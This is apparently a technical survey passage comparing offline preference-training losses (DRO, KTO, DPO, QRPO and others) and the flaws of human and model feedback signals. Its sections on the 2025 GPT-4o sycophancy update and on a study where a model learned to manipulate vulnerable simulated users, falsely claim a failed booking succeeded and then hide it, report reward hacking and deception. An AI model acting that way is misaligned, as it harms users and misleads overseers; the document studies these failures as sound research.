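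Generating fresh responses also had drawbacks. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 GPUs to generate text alongside 32 for training. On the instruction task, training was too unstable to use when they updated the response-generating copy of the model only every 100 steps. In mathematics, the variety of the model's next tokens fell substantially in every run except the offline one. The offline run may have had the same problem, but they measured variety on text from the old copy, which could have hidden it.

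In a smaller experiment, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to turn conversational requests into sound settings in a strict format. With low regularisation, offline DPO often broke the format on unfamiliar requests, while online GRPO kept to it. The online model received a score of −1 whenever it wrote something malformed. The offline model never got this feedback, because the probabilities of responses outside its pairs changed without supervision.

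Missing coverage may not explain the whole gap between offline and online training. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both eventually made models worse as they moved away from the reference, but offline training did so more. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to the mismatched penalty instead.

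A log from another source can also be better to train on than the model's own output. Zhao and colleagues note that external responses can expose a model to behaviour that it wouldn't yet produce reliably, while its own responses show the mistakes it actually makes. Matrenok and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On Magpie-Air, where a stronger model had written the responses, most of the methods they tested did best when trained on the dataset's responses. On UltraFeedback, where the responses were worse than what the starting models could write, most did best when trained on new responses from those models.

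## What a single score measures, and how it can mislead

DRO and its relatives fit whatever numbers the log contains. A better loss can get closer to the optimal policy for those numbers, but it can't correct numbers that measure the wrong thing. It helps to think of a score as a sum of four parts:

score = q(x,y) + b + g(x,y) + ε

Here q is the quality the developer cares about, b is the leniency of whoever gave the score, and g is anything that raises the score without making the response better, such as flattery. The random error, ε, has an average of zero, so it averages out over enough records. Leniency averages out only if strict and lenient people rate the same mix of responses. More data never removes g, because it is part of the response and affects every score the response gets.

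### Where scores come from

A thumbs-up means one reader liked an answer enough to click. Readers often can't tell whether an answer is correct, so the click mostly measures how satisfied they were at that moment.

Paid raters work from guidelines and can look things up, and each point on their scale usually has a description. The scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), for example, runs from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Raters' scores are still noisy. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), four people rated the same responses from 1 to 7, and the fourth person's rating differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points on average. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, so a one-point error is large relative to the part of the scale that people mostly used.

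Reward models inherit the errors of the ratings or comparisons they are trained on and add their own. If a model is trained to predict ratings, its scores have the same meaning as the ratings. Training on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss teaches a model only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so its zero point can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. The best reward model of Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. They warn that such scores are meaningful only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. QRPO avoids this problem by using ranks, but a method with one threshold for the whole batch can't use such scores, and DRO's value network would have to learn an arbitrary zero point for every prompt.

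In many experiments the rater is a language model. GPT-4 gave all the scores in UltraFeedback, the dataset that Richemond and colleagues used to test DRO, so their data had none of the many differences in leniency between people found in a log of user clicks. The scores also may not be very accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a small reward model trained on UltraFeedback was hardly better than chance at telling great chat answers from good ones.

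Automatic checks give the same program the same score every time, which largely removes rater leniency and random error. They can still pass flawed work. A program can pass by recognising the test inputs, and a mathematical solution can reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel. Running the check again doesn't correct these errors, because it gives the same score.

### Strict and lenient raters

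Suppose two users, one strict and one lenient, ask the same question and get different but equally good answers. The strict user gives the first answer a 3, and the lenient user gives the second a 5. DRO's value network takes only the prompt as input, so it must output the same V for both answers, and the best value at the start of training is 4. The residuals are then −1 and +1, so the update makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. At τ = 1, a perfect fit would raise the odds of the second answer against the first by a factor of e², or about 7.4, although neither is better.

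If one person had rated both answers, b would have been the same in both scores. The strict user would have given 3 and 3, and the lenient one 5 and 5. Leniency cancels in the difference for the same reason that V* does.

When strict and lenient users rate each response equally often, single scores still lead to the right policy. In the running example, A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 2. If half the users add a point to everything and the other half subtract one, the average scores stay the same, and so does the optimal policy. However, comparing responses takes more data when different people rate them. Suppose leniency varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's ratings vary around their own standard with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two scores has a variance of 2.5 if they come from different people and 0.5 if they come from the same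 person, so separate raters must supply five times as many ratings for the same precision.

The policy goes wrong when users' leniency depends on the response. For example, C may come from an early version of the model, when most users were demanding experts, and B from a later version, when users were easier to please. If B's users add a point and C's users subtract one, the averages for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 1. At τ = 1, the optimal policy for these scores gives B a probability of 0.680 instead of 0.292, and C a probability of 0.167 instead of 0.529. Collecting more data in the same way would make the averages more precise without correcting this error.

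If the log identifies users, a developer can give the value network each user's identity as an input, or subtract each user's average score from their individual scores. The policy doesn't need this information. Either correction requires several scores per user, since a single low score could come from a strict user or a bad answer. Subtracting averages also removes some real differences in answer quality, because a user who asks hard questions and gets poor answers looks strict.

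Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. One person might score a set of responses from 1 to 5, while another scores the same set from 3 to 4. Subtracting an average doesn't fix this. A judgment that one response is better than another isn't affected, because it stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order.

### Who votes

Voting is optional, so most answers probably never get a vote, and the people who do vote aren't a random sample. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to tell how much this matters. Suppose answer B flatters the reader, answer C is accurate but dull, and 10,000 people read each. People who dislike either answer vote on it 1% of the time. People who like an answer vote on it 4% of the time for B and 0.5% for C.

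| | Readers who like it | Thumbs-up | Readers who dislike it | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6,000 | 240 | 4,000 | 40 | 86% |
| C | 9,000 | 45 | 1,000 | 10 | 82% |

Readers like C much more often, but B has the better record in the log. If satisfied readers had voted on B and C at the same rate, the order in the log would have been right, but the percentages would still have been wrong.

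Weighting each vote by one divided by the reader's chance of voting would correct the bias from voluntary voting, but that chance depends on whether the reader liked the answer, which is unknown for readers who don't vote. A developer could instead ask a random sample of readers for ratings and compare them with the voluntary votes. Optional side-by-side comparisons would also attract an unrepresentative group, but everyone who voted would have judged both answers.

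Some companies predict the click itself, so a response with no click counts as zero. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this approach for chat models already in use. Its developers trained small models to predict whether a response would be followed by a given user signal, labeling each response 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. In the example, these labels would average 0.024 for B and 0.0045 for C, so B would look more than five times as good. After trying various signals, the developers kept only two predictors, one for thumbs-ups and one for whether the user continues the conversation. They used these to select responses for rejection sampling, and they say that how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

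*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a reward model that predicts how likely an answer is to get a "Love" reaction. Over ten versions of a chat model, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions from users. This is a good result for predicting reactions, though ten versions is a small sample. It does not show whether the answers people love are better. The paper suggests using the predictor to block releases that would lower the Love rate, but an update that made the model flatter users would probably pass that test.

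Other researchers look for feedback in what users write next, so users don't have to press a button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations and tested whether the content of a user's complaint, such as a request for clarification, could improve a model more than just knowing that the user complained. The content helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes recalculating the probability of each token in the model's earlier answer with the user's reply included in the context. If the user asked for a more direct answer, filler words become less likely once the reply is included, and training lowers their probability while raising that of the useful part. This gives feedback on individual tokens without a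 score. But users who leave satisfied and users who give up both write nothing, so this feedback also has a selection problem.

### Ratings against comparisons

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same conclusions. They hired 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half rated single responses from the model Alpaca-7B on a scale of 1 to 7, and the other half compared the same responses in 500 pairs. They combined three people's judgments for each item and checked which response in each pair the ratings favoured. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of rating and comparison results.

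| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables reverse the two figures.) In most of the pairs where the results differed, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, about a third of the cases in which both gave a winner.

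Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. Combined verdicts should agree more often than that because they are less noisy, so the format probably matters somewhat, but the headline figure of about 60% exaggerates its effect.

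The effect on trained models was also unclear. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and had each choose the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. When people compared these responses with those of a stronger model, the ratings model's choices won 39.2% of the time, the comparison model's choices won 45.1%, and unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9%. When people rated the responses separately, the gains over unselected Alpaca responses were nearly the same, at 5 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparison model. Each type of feedback looked relatively better when the test used the same type. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because there were almost twice as many comparisons as ratings, and the comparisons cost four times as much to collect.

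Wang and colleagues had raters score two responses to each prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities, then say which was better and by how much. The preference correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when those scores were equal, the raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons revealed differences that the five-point scale did not.

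The researchers then trained reward models on each type of data, starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They tested how often the models picked the better response in RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, only which response is better | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
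| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the comparisons included the strength of preference. Combining the two did best, but the researchers chose each model's checkpoints partly by their RewardBench scores, so differences of less than a point mean little.

These results are only partly relevant to a log of single responses, because the raters saw both responses together, which helps them keep their standards consistent within a pair. Bansal and colleagues found that side-by-side ratings disagreed with separate ratings on 58% of pairs, about as often as comparisons did. RewardBench also tests only how a reward model orders two responses to the same prompt, so a model can do well even if its scores mean nothing on their own.

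*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains in theory when comparisons should work better than ratings. It assumes that raters distort the true quality but that their average ratings still rank responses correctly. In the main example, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the average rating is its square, so responses with qualities of 0.2 and 0.3 get 0.04 and 0.09, and the gap between them halves. With this distortion, halving the learned policy's error takes 16 times as many ratings in the worst case, while four times as many comparisons are enough if the comparisons are undistorted.

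But this advantage comes from assuming that only ratings are distorted. Ji and colleagues also analyse a problem with two responses in which comparisons have the same distortion. Ratings then need fewer samples unless they are extremely noisy, with a variance above 4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers infer that people's comparisons must be less biased in practice, since methods based on them have worked so well, but they don't measure that bias. Their model also has only one rater, so it leaves out the clearest advantage of comparisons, which is that they are less affected by differences in leniency between raters.

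The distortion changes the policy DRO learns, as well as slowing learning. Ji and colleagues only need to find the best response, which stays the same as long as the scores rank the responses correctly. DRO also uses the size of the differences between scores. At τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 in quality should multiply the relative odds of two responses by 2.7. If the scores shrink that gap to 0.05, DRO multiplies the odds by only 1.6, however much data the log contains.

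### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed the model's memory of users and its training data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

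OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the votes were probably part of the cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how large a part. The case also isn't evidence against any offline loss, because the training OpenAI describes is on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses and several reward signals score them.

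The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. A small group of users tried the new model, and the results looked good. In such tests, OpenAI normally measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users like flattery, all three can improve when the model flatters them more. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response instead.

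### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in a controlled setting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, and used other language models to play the users and score the conversations. In each round, they collected conversations between the model and the simulated users, labelled the highest-scoring ones as good and the lowest-scoring ones as bad, and trained the model on both with KTO. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

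Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to please users. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or become violent. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

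At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable to manipulation and had the others reward good advice. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly.

The regularised objective has a separate solution for each prompt, and here the prompt includes a description of the user, which helps to explain why such a small group matters. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and a vulnerable user scores that answer 1 and every other answer 0. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives this user the harmful answer 99.6% of the time, whether such users are 2% of the population or 0.2%. If the model couldn't tell users apart, the harmful answer would average only 0.02 in the 2% case,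 and training would make it rarer.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the manipulation in two ways. First, they mixed standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to find harmful conversations and either removed these from the training data or labelled them as bad examples. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the error and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

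The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users would teach a model to manipulate them. In the main therapy test, the vulnerable users were also easy to identify because their descriptions presented them as gullible or dependent, although the researchers report that the effect persisted without such hints. Larger models, including Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

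### Faults of the signal and faults of the loss

Williams and colleagues attribute the manipulation to the feedback, not to KTO. In early experiments, they got similar results by fine-tuning the model on the best-scoring conversations. KTO's protection against noisy labels wouldn't help here, because vulnerable users consistently reward the harmful answer.

Preference pairs would probably not have helped either. If the same vulnerable user saw both an honest answer and a flattering one, they would choose the flattering one. In the sum at the start of this section, b cancels when two responses are compared, but g doesn't, because it differs between them. A user who can't see that a booking failed would also prefer the answer that claims success. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's usual measures included side-by-side preferences and didn't indicate a problem, though the company doesn't report the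 preference results separately.

Changing who judges, or what they can see, is more likely to work. A rater who can read the tool's output would notice the lie about the booking. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are also harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But they also cite a study in which ordinary RLHF taught models to convince paid raters of wrong answers.

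The loss still affects how far a bad signal can move the policy. With the same harmful answer and the same vulnerable user, DRO's optimal policy at τ = 1 gives that answer only 2.7% of the time, while KTO has no such limit. A fixed log also offers protection, because training on it can directly reward only manipulation the log already contains. Refreshing the data and the reference policy solves the coverage problem but removes both protections, because each round can move the policy further from the original reference and users can reward any new manipulation the model has found.

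## Comparison with pairwise objectives

When a log contains two scored responses to the same prompt, a developer can treat them as separate records or train on the difference between them. With squared losses, these options are closely related, because DRO with a perfectly fitted V is already a pairwise method.

### The second response as an estimate of V

As in the derivation of DRO-P, write u for the score minus τ times the log-ratio. With the best V for the current policy, the DRO loss on a prompt is half the variance of u. A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so

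L(π) = ½ Var_μ(u) = ¼ E[ (u₁ − u₂)² ]

where both responses come from the logging policy μ. In the running example, u for the untrained policy is just the score. If the log has the reference policy's proportions, two draws give A and B 30% of the time, A and C 20% and B and C 12%. The average squared difference is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.12 × 1 = 1.22. A quarter of this is 0.305, the loss found earlier for the untrained policy with V = 0.7.

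(Appendix B of the DRO paper prints ½ instead of ¼ and draws both responses from π. The first slip only rescales the loss. The second matters more, because a fixed log has no scores for new responses from the current policy.)

In the pairwise form, each response's u acts as an estimate of V for the other response. This estimate is noisy because it comes from a single draw. In this example, V should be 0.7, but the second response gives 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.78. However, the gradient is correct on average, and the developer doesn't have to train a second network. DRO's value network reduces the noise by learning from many prompts, but it adds its own errors when it generalises badly.

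Writing out u₁ − u₂, with ℓ for the log-ratio, gives the loss of REBEL, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024:

( [ r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ] − τ [ ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ ] )²

REBEL fits differences in log-ratios to differences in scores. It is designed for repeated rounds, but Matrenok and colleagues point out that a single round already fits the optimal policy for the original reference.

The same idea extends to more than two responses. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model for businesses, describes a loss called Contrastive Policy Gradient. For k responses to a prompt, this loss adds up (u_i − u_j)² over all pairs and divides by k − 1. This equals k times the sample variance of u, so it is the DRO loss with V fitted separately for each prompt. The responses can come from any source, and the method needs neither importance weights nor a value network. Cohere mostly used it offline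 and on-policy. When used on-policy, it is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each response with the average of the others.

If the log contains only preferences, the score difference is unknown. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) replaces it with a constant:

( ℓ_w − ℓ_l − 1/(2τ) )²

Multiplying the IPO loss by τ² shows that IPO treats every preferred response as scoring ½ more than the rejected one. In the example at τ = 1, C should be ½ above B, B ½ above A, and C ½ above A, which is impossible. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit puts neighbouring responses ⅓ apart. This fit would be the same if C scored 20 instead of 2.

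### What a pair cancels and what it discards

Subtracting one response's score from another's removes whatever the two scores share. This includes V*, the prompt's difficulty and, if one person rated both responses, that person's leniency. Subtraction also removes the overall level of the scores, so programs that pass one and two of 50 tests differ by as much as programs that pass 49 and 50. Matrenok and colleagues object that a pairwise loss can lower the probability of a good response because the other one is slightly better, even if the model could learn from both.

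If the log contains every response, the level of the rewards doesn't affect the optimal policy, which depends only on differences between rewards. The level is useful when some responses are missing, because a correct V* determines the total probability of the missing responses, as in the earlier log without C.

However, a method can use the level only if it has something to compare the level with. DRO with a separate V for each prompt has the same loss as the pairwise form, so it also leaves that total undetermined. Single-response methods can therefore benefit from the level only by using information from outside the pair. DRO uses a value network that generalises from other prompts, and QRPO uses a V* known in advance.

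Binary preferences also discard how much better one response is than the other. DPO can recover this gap if many people judge each pair and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If 88% prefer C to A, the fitted gap is 2, as it should be. With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, the model has to infer these percentages from similar pairs. On any single pair, DPO's loss keeps falling no matter how wide the gap gets.

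Ethayarajh and colleagues identify a different problem. They prove that when people disagree, DPO's optimal policy can give a higher probability to the response that only a minority prefers. In the example, suppose 60% of people prefer B to A. At τ = 1, DPO multiplies the reference odds of B to A (0.3/0.5 = 0.6) by 1.5, which gives 0.9, so A remains more likely. With equal weights, each KTO update would instead make B more likely relative to A. But DPO's result is the intended result of the regularised objective, since a 60% majority is weak evidence and the reference policy favours A. At τ = 0.1, the odds would be about 35 to 1 for B.

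### When both responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, which can widen even while both fall. Suppose people prefer B to A, nobody has compared either with C, and τ = 1. These two policies have the same DPO loss, 0.127:

| Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0.184 | 0.815 | 0.001 |
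| −4 | −2 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.950 |

In the second row, training has made the preferred response much less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. The probability has gone to C, which happens to be the best response, but the DPO loss would be the same if C were nonsense.

Displacement can't happen on this pair in the small model with one adjustable logit per response. A DPO update there raises B's logit and lowers A's by the same amount, so the probability of B always rises. Displacement can happen in a real network, which uses the same parameters for both responses. Suppose one parameter w adds 2w to A's logit, w to B's and nothing to C's. Lowering w raises B's logit relative to A's, so DPO lowers it. At w = −2, B's logit has risen by 2 relative to A's, but the probability of B has fallen from 0.3 to 0.163, and that of C has risen to 0.801.

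Matrenok and colleagues cite two earlier papers on this effect and argue that it makes long training unstable by shifting probability to text outside the dataset. They say absolute targets avoid the problem because each response must reach a particular log-ratio, not just the correct gap between two responses.

In the reported results, QRPO avoids displacement only at moderate regularisation. At τ = 0.01 and below, it also lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. This happens because of QRPO's high threshold, but the lost probability still goes to responses without scores. QRPO got its best chat results at an even smaller τ, so avoiding displacement can't explain those results.

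DRO offers less protection than QRPO against probability shifting to unlogged responses, because its V can change during training and causes this shift when it is too high. KTO can have the same problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that too high a learning rate lowers the log-ratios of both desirable and undesirable responses.

### KTO against DPO

The results most favourable to single-response labels come from the KTO paper. Ethayarajh and colleagues took preference datasets and labelled the preferred response in each pair desirable and the other undesirable. They then trained KTO on the individual labelled responses and DPO on the original pairs.

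"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" first compared KTO with DPO on seven models, from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia to a 30-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against responses from the dataset that people had preferred. When ordinary fine-tuning came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the Pythia models showed no significant difference.

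An even simpler single-response method is to run a version of PPO on the fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. Surprisingly, it matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama, although it was sensitive to its settings.

The largest difference appeared when they trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

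| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

The last row is the most relevant to single-trajectory data. KTO still beat DPO by 10 points on GSM8K after the researchers discarded half the data by keeping only one response from each pair. If the test used 200 problems, as the scores suggest, the standard error of a difference is about 5 points. KTO's 13.5-point lead with all the data is then unlikely to be chance, the 10-point lead is less certain, and the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of KTO could easily be chance.

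The setup probably didn't favour KTO, because most of the experiments used DPO's default learning rate for every method, and the researchers now recommend a rate two to ten times higher for KTO. However, DPO raised the starting model's GSM8K score by only one point, so it may have been a weak baseline on this task.

Another one-response test used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which the responses to a prompt don't depend on each other. Mistral 7B won 65.2% of comparisons with the dataset's responses after KTO on all the data. It won 63.1% after KTO on one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, and 60.0% after DPO. KTO on one response per prompt therefore did at least about as well as DPO, but its 3.1-point lead could be chance, since the 90% confidence intervals are about ±3.6 points.

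Splitting pairs also makes the task easier than learning from real votes. Each pair supplies one good label and one bad label, so hard prompts get as many good labels as easy ones, and the prompt alone doesn't help predict the label. This is still true if one response is discarded, because the other's label depends on which of the two was better. With real votes, easy prompts would get mostly thumbs-ups. The tests on split pairs therefore largely avoid the problem that V* creates for single responses.

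Later comparisons were less favourable to KTO. Matrenok and colleagues left it out of their experiments partly because Meng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the pairwise method SimPO, had found that KTO did worse than DPO and SimPO on similar benchmarks. Ji and colleagues trained models with DRO, KTO and DPO on mathematics solutions marked right or wrong. With the Gemma model, DPO beat KTO by 13.0 points on GSM8K, almost the exact reverse of the result on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback covers general instructions, so the better method may depend on the training data. DRO was roughly level with DPO in the mathematics experiments, which suggests that KTO's weakness there doesn't extend to all single-response losses.

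### QRPO against DPO, SimPO and REBEL

Matrenok and colleagues ran a broader comparison, training 225 models with each method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, each on Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. For every combination of model and dataset, they tried nine settings of τ and the learning rate in six data arrangements. The arrangements differed in whether they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and whether the training responses came from the dataset or the model itself.

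All four methods learned from the same reward model, ArmoRM. QRPO used ranks computed from its scores, REBEL used score differences, and DPO and SimPO used only which response scored higher. SimPO resembles DPO but replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for answer length, for the version of each method that did best on validation data.

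| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO was first or tied for first in every column, but its lead over SimPO was at most 2.8 points and nearly disappeared with Mistral. On ArmoRM's unadjusted scores for held-out prompts, however, a pairwise method came first in all four cases, sometimes by less than the variation between training runs. QRPO led on ArmoRM scores only with the Llama model and only after a length adjustment.

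The researchers also trained Llama to solve programming problems from LeetCode, using the share of test cases passed as the score.

| Training | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points, roughly the sum of their margins of error. Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's success to keeping the absolute score, which the baselines lose when they convert it to preferences. The table doesn't fit that explanation well, because DPO scored 4.1 points higher than REBEL, which keeps the exact difference in pass rates that DPO discards. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO also beat REBEL in three columns and trailed by 0.1 in the fourth. Knowing the size of the difference evidently didn't help much in these tests,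 and QRPO also discards it by using ranks.

The experiments don't separate the effect of QRPO's fixed threshold from the effect of putting all scores on the same scale, so either may have helped it more. QRPO also had extra information from the reference policy's new responses. On Magpie-Air, however, it had only one of these per prompt, so its target there was in effect a comparison too.

### Length bias

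Judges and reward models often favour longer answers even when the longer answers are no better, so a model trained on their verdicts can become wordier. In an extreme case from the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama with DPO without fine-tuning it first. Its answers became much longer, and it rambled and invented whole conversations. With KTO, the average length stayed about the same.

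Matrenok and colleagues measured length bias in their best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air. They compared the length of each test answer with the lengths of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, then checked whether relatively longer answers had higher log-ratios. This was true for DPO and, to the same extent, for SimPO, although SimPO's answers were shorter on average. The pattern was much weaker for QRPO and REBEL.

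REBEL trains on pairs, so pairing alone can't be the cause. Matrenok and colleagues suspect the conversion to binary preferences, because ArmoRM's developers had trained it to counteract length bias in its scores. The conversion could bring that bias back. Suppose the longer of two responses scores 0.1 higher in nine pairs out of ten and 0.9 lower in the tenth. The average difference is zero, so the scores don't push REBEL towards longer responses. But the binary labels that DPO learns from favour the longer response nine times out of ten.

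In the UltraFeedback experiments, QRPO's Llama model won 65.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before the adjustment for length and 49.8% after it. The large drop suggests that its answers were long and that the judge favored them for their length. DPO's win rate rose from 34.3% to 39.4% with the same adjustment. Using numerical scores may therefore weaken the link between length and log-ratio without preventing long answers.

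### Pairwise and pointwise losses on the same pairs

Methods being compared usually differ in several ways at once, such as the shape of the loss, the use of a reference policy and the amount of tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to isolate the effect of comparing responses. They trained models with four pairwise losses and four that they call pointwise, in which each response has its own target or direction. They used the same fine-tuned starting model and preference pairs for every method, and tried at least six regularisation strengths and four learning rates for each.

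The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model won 2.6%.

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight methods rank highest, so this would happen by chance one time in 70. The same separation held for Mistral 7B on all its measures. It didn't seem to matter whether a method used log-ratios or, like ORPO and ASFT, the odds of a response under the policy alone.

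The difference was smaller or absent elsewhere. Results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama on UltraFeedback were mixed. When the same model learned to summarise Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the pointwise APO-Zero came first. On mathematics, the pairwise losses matched or beat the pointwise ones with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by the average log-ratio of each prompt's responses. A pairwise loss pushes the two log-ratios in opposite directions with equal force, so it doesn't directly change their average, while pointwise losses can. If the scaled log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses are 3 and 1, DPO's loss is already low, but cross-entropy with a threshold of zero still pushes the rejected response's log-ratio down. They suggest that this uses up capacity the model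 could have used for harder pairs. The model has more than enough capacity on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones for either kind of loss to do well, so the difference appears on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The explanation fits the results and some toy experiments, but they tested too few combinations of model and task to rule out other explanations.

These tests don't include KTO, DRO or QRPO, but they do include APO-Zero, which is the same as KTO with equal weights and z₀ set to zero, apart from a constant. APO-Zero was the best pointwise method on Arena-Hard and finished 1.7 points behind DPO, which is within the margin of error. With both methods tuned, APO-Zero therefore showed nothing like KTO's large advantage over DPO on GSM8K, although the different benchmark and the missing z₀ could explain some of the difference.

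Cal-DPO adds absolute targets to DPO's loss. For every prompt, it pushes the log-ratio of the preferred response towards 1/(2τ) and that of the rejected response towards −1/(2τ). These targets penalise likelihood displacement directly, yet Cal-DPO did 3.8 points worse than DPO. Absolute targets apparently do not help by themselves, at least when they ignore how good the responses are.

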